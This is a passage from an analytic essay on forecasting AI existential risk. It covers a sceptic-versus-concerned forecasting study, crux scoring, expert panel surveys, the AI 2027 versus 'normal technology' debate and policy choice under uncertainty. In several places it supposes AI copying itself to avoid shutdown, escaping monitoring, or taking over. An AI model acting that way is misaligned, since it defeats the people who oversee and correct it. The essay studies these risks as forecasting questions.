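The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the Institute expected each to put the risk above 10%. It began recruiting them from recommendations by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued online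 and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could state the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

The changes in the concerned group's estimates are directly relevant to Schubert's claim about sleepwalk bias. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Three of those six said they did so because officials and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%. Another, who went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, wrote, "I did not really include this as part of my original model", which is the omission Schubert described. But only three people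 gave this reason, and the one who moved furthest still thought the risk was 30%.

The two groups agreed about more than you would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought AI would very probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. They differed more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. The disagreement about adaptation is therefore partly about timing, since a society with four centuries to adapt is in a much better position than one with two decades.

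The study's definition of existential catastrophe also leaves out part of what pessimists fear. It covers only extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Permanently losing control to AI would not count if the population remained large and prosperous. One concerned participant lowered an estimate after coming to think that AI was more likely to take over without causing such a collapse.

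### How to score a crux

People often call a question a crux because one possible answer would shock them, even when they are almost certain they won't get that answer. They can't expect to learn much from such a question, so Rosenberg and colleagues weight each change of mind by how likely it is.

In one of their examples, a worried forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. She can expect her estimate to move by

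0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 percentage points

The table adds a sceptic whose figures are close to the median sceptic's in the study.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance that AI shows this behaviour by 2030 | 35% | 1% |
| Risk if it does | 28% | 1% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 15.7% | 0.09% |
| Expected change in the estimate | 5.6 points | 0.02 points |

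The sceptic would raise his estimate of the risk tenfold if AI behaved this way, but he expects to change it very little because he doesn't think AI will. Anyone who starts with a very low estimate must think a large increase is unlikely. A forecaster at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later having good reason to say 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%.

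The study's own score uses logarithms, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event in the question, the value of learning whether C happens is the expected fall in uncertainty:

value = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))]

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). H is largest when p is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. For the worried forecaster, the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty.

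Learning the answer to a question can change both people's views without reducing their disagreement. If AI does behave this way, the gap between these two grows from about 20 points to 27, and if it doesn't, the gap shrinks to about 16. So Rosenberg and colleagues use a second score to measure whether two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer. The best questions for reducing disagreement are those where people disagree about what will happen but agree about what it would mean.

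### What the cruxes explained

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the Institute collected forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. None of the questions tested came close to settling the dispute.

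The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the government would require AI models to be tested before deployment, while the median sceptic gave 10%. Neither would have changed their risk estimate if this happened. The concerned participants expected the government to act, but didn't think this rule would help much. They expected more from a separate measure on AI regulation, which would have left their median risk estimate at 18% if adopted and about 28% if not.

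Such conditional estimates don't measure what a law would achieve. Governments might pass strict laws only because AI had become frightening, and those laws could reduce the danger and still be a sign that it was high.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and to new lethal technologies. Concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether people it respected would change their minds. This could be conformity, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would treat such a change as a sign of important new information.

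Another question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The concerned group's median probability was 10% and the sceptics' was 20%. Unless the study's criteria were unusually strict, the proofs of 2026 have settled the question. By both groups' own estimates, the answer should barely affect their views of the risk. But Dwarkesh Patel brought his forecast for superintelligence forward by several years, mainly because of mathematics. Crux scores depend on people's predictions of what will change their minds, and those predictions may be poor.

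The study also had only 22 participants, whom the Institute chose because they disagreed, and it didn't ask how they would react if several surprising things happened together. Better questions may exist. *Conditional Trees*, a related study by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, drew 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. AI could make such work much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is not yet known whether they are equally good at the conditional questions that crux scoring needs.

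### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. It surveys many of the same people repeatedly to show how events change their views. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with answers from April and May 2026 on a ten-point scale of AI's impact by 2040, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, closing just over half of the gap.

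The next survey, in May and June, covered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of this catastrophe in two cases. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

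| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel both attributed the difference to faster progress leaving policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one reached this size. The published arguments also divide over speed and warning shots, so the panel is good evidence that those arguments address the right issues, but much weaker evidence about the answers.

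AI progress has also been outpacing the panel's forecasts. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The wording of questions also makes forecasts harder to assess. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released. The Forecasting Research Institute also revised its first report after readers found an error in how it had framed a question asking panellists to predict one another's views, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

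### Where the two camps agree

The camps behind *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" tried a more direct method. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini had drafted.

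Both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that the world would not be normal at all if such systems arrived and spread within a decade. They thought AI might outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They also expected that AI would not yet be discovering new science independently in early 2029. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that last forecast look too cautious, although Claude worked on it with a mathematician.

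The two groups disagree about how strong AGI could be developed. Kokotajlo and his two co-authors think companies could build it by automating their own research, and their median dates at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the project's forecasts have since moved slightly earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't be built in the laboratory because it would need feedback from real-world use, which would limit the pace of development. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

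Narayanan and Kapoor find a middle position between the two camps hard to define, because the camps disagree about what holds AI back and base their predicted dates on that. Automating research would remove the obstacle and accelerate progress if the obstacle is research inside companies, but would leave it in place if it is a lack of real-world experience. Someone who averages the two dates therefore has no reason to expect anything to happen in the resulting year.

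One reader of the statement proposed a middle case, in which AI does 60–70% of the work of AI research while people still supply the important ideas, so research speeds up without runaway acceleration. This is coherent, but companies would keep trying to automate the rest, so it may only be a stage on the way to one of the other two cases.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a group of past cases that seem similar enough to suggest a probability. People who compare AI with past technologies usually expect gradual change, and those who compare it with past disasters usually expect a late but useful response. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which was followed by the extinction of large mammals on most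 continents.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 0.1% if AI resembles past technologies and 50% if it resembles the arrival of a more capable species. If she is 90% confident in the first comparison, her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. If she is 99% confident, it is about 0.6%. In both cases, most of her estimate comes from the comparison she considers less likely to hold, so it is of little use for two people to argue about which comparison is best instead of how much weight the less likely one deserves.

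Past technologies, past disasters and the fate of other species are all flawed comparisons for AI. Earlier technologies had no aims of their own, and past disasters could not plan against the people responding to them. People also design AI and test it before release, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. But a forecaster can use all three comparisons without deciding which one AI most resembles, because each can inform a different part of the forecast. Past disasters are evidence about whether people will try to respond, and past technologies are evidence about how soon organisations will adopt AI. The fate of other species is evidence about what might happen if AI had escaped control and people could no longer compete with it.

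Data can also improve an estimate within a class. One concerned participant lowered an estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

### Charges of bias

Both sides can explain away the other's opinions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that people who are already too pessimistic about catastrophes may be more likely to become experts in them. Its evidence is that participants in the 2022 tournament who worried about one kind of catastrophe also tended to worry about seemingly unrelated ones. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* adds that people who work on AI safety have a personal stake, because if they are right, their work is among the most important in history.

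*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Pessimists can cite this as evidence that optimists haven't studied the problem, but the same pattern would appear if only people who were already worried read about safety. Staff at AI companies may be biased by their financial stake, and superforecasters by having built their reputations on questions where predicting little change is often correct.

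These charges may affect how much weight an opinion deserves, but they are very little evidence about AI. If someone would announce a disaster whether or not one was coming, the announcement isn't evidence either way, and a listener should return to her earlier belief rather than conclude that she is safe. The person's arguments may still be good, and she can examine them without trusting their source.

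Sleepwalk bias is a charge of this kind, and it is most useful as a prompt to check whether a particular forecast has left out people's response to the risk. The participant who admitted to omitting regulation made that check and changed their forecast by three points. That result is more informative than a general suspicion that pessimists exaggerate.

### What a detailed scenario can show

A scenario such as *AI 2027* describes a possible route to catastrophe in detail. One plausible route is a good answer to the claim that AI could never take over. But each extra detail makes a story more vivid and less likely to be exactly right. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about a 12% chance of coming true.

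Critics can't multiply the probabilities of the steps in one scenario and use the result as the chance of catastrophe, because a different series of steps might lead to the same outcome. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Multiplying the probabilities makes either outcome look unlikely, so the calculation is sound only if every step is necessary. The same condition applies to optimists' accounts of successful adaptation.

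Scenarios are more useful as evidence when they contain dated predictions that people can check. Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the scenario's technical forecasts held up. It predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. Most of its political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts did not hold up. A scenario's forecasts of how governments and the public will respond therefore probably deserve the least confidence, whether the scenario ends well or badly.

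### Evidence that fits both views

Because the search for near-term disagreements failed, people would learn less from several quiet years than they might hope. Suppose one forecaster expects no fast takeoff in the next decade, and another thinks there is a 10% chance each year that one begins. A listener who finds them equally credible should move from 50% to about 53% in favour of the first after one quiet year, and to about 63% after five. Each quiet year is only weak evidence against a fast takeoff, and it also uses up time for preparation.

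A catastrophe by 2100 would leave few people to compare the forecasts, and the absence of one would be only weak evidence for the sceptics. The sceptics' median probability of no catastrophe was 99.88%, and the concerned group's was 80%, so reaching 2100 safely would favour the sceptics by a ratio of only about 1.25 to 1.

A successful response to a risk can look the same as a false alarm, as with Y2K, which makes the disagreement harder to assess. Forecasters can help by saying in advance what they would expect to see along the way. If a developer reports that new monitoring stopped 50 attempted escapes by AI systems in a year, the absence of a disaster that year no longer looks like proof that the danger was imaginary. If better detection finds no attempts, the warning looks weaker.

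Other observations could distinguish between the two camps' views sooner. The most useful may be whether progress keeps accelerating as AI takes over more of the research, and whether AI becomes reliable in unfamiliar situations without years of use in each one. The joint statement says its authors are working on measures of this kind.

Better measurement would not settle all of the dispute. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI, sorts the premises people rely on into definitional, factual, causal and moral. Two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about how much present benefit to give up for a safer future.

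### Choosing policy before the dispute is settled

Governments have to decide whether to act before the disagreement is settled, but they can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on the size of the risk. Even the sceptics' median estimate, a 0.12% chance that AI kills all eight billion people, amounts to about 10 million expected deaths, which justifies a serious effort to reduce the risk. Several sceptics in the collaboration said so, and one described a 1% risk as high.

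The joint statement lists measures that both camps support. They want developers to disclose their safety precautions, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They want governments to employ people who understand AI and to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep today's systems from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. These measures would catch ordinary faults if AI remains a normal technology and provide some warning and protection if it doesn't.

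Other policies are beneficial under only one view. Halting advanced AI for several years could prevent a catastrophe if a fast takeoff is near, but it would delay medicines and economic growth for little gain if it isn't. Encouraging rapid adoption with no new rules would bring those benefits sooner if a fast takeoff isn't near, but it could allow a catastrophe if one is. The table uses invented values, in arbitrary units, to show how the choice depends on the probability of a fast takeoff.

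| Policy | Value if AI stays normal | Value if a fast takeoff is near |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audits, incident reports and better security | +2 | +10 |
| A halt lasting several years | −20 | +60 |
| Rapid adoption with no new rules | +5 | −40 |

With these numbers, rapid adoption is best if the probability is below about 6%, a halt is best if it is above about 31%, and audits are best in between. So a policy that helps under both views isn't necessarily the right one. Someone confident that a takeoff is near can reasonably think audits are far too little. The joint statement hides a disagreement of this kind. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect other methods of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman unless researchers have solved alignment, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect those methods to provide much of the control.

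A government can also prepare for a costly policy without adopting it. It could pass a law that allows it to halt large training runs, and work out with other countries how to verify that everyone has stopped. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for roughly this kind of preparation. If preparing loses 1 unit of value whatever happens and gains 30 in a fast takeoff, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a fast takeoff is above about 3%.

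Preparation helps only if people recognise when to use it, and by then they may have months or less. Both sides would therefore need to agree beforehand on what evidence would start a halt and what would end it. Sceptics will worry that a halt could become permanent because no evidence of safety is ever good enough, while pessimists will worry that companies will argue about the evidence until it is too late. Crux scoring could help because it makes each side say in advance which results would change its mind and by how much.
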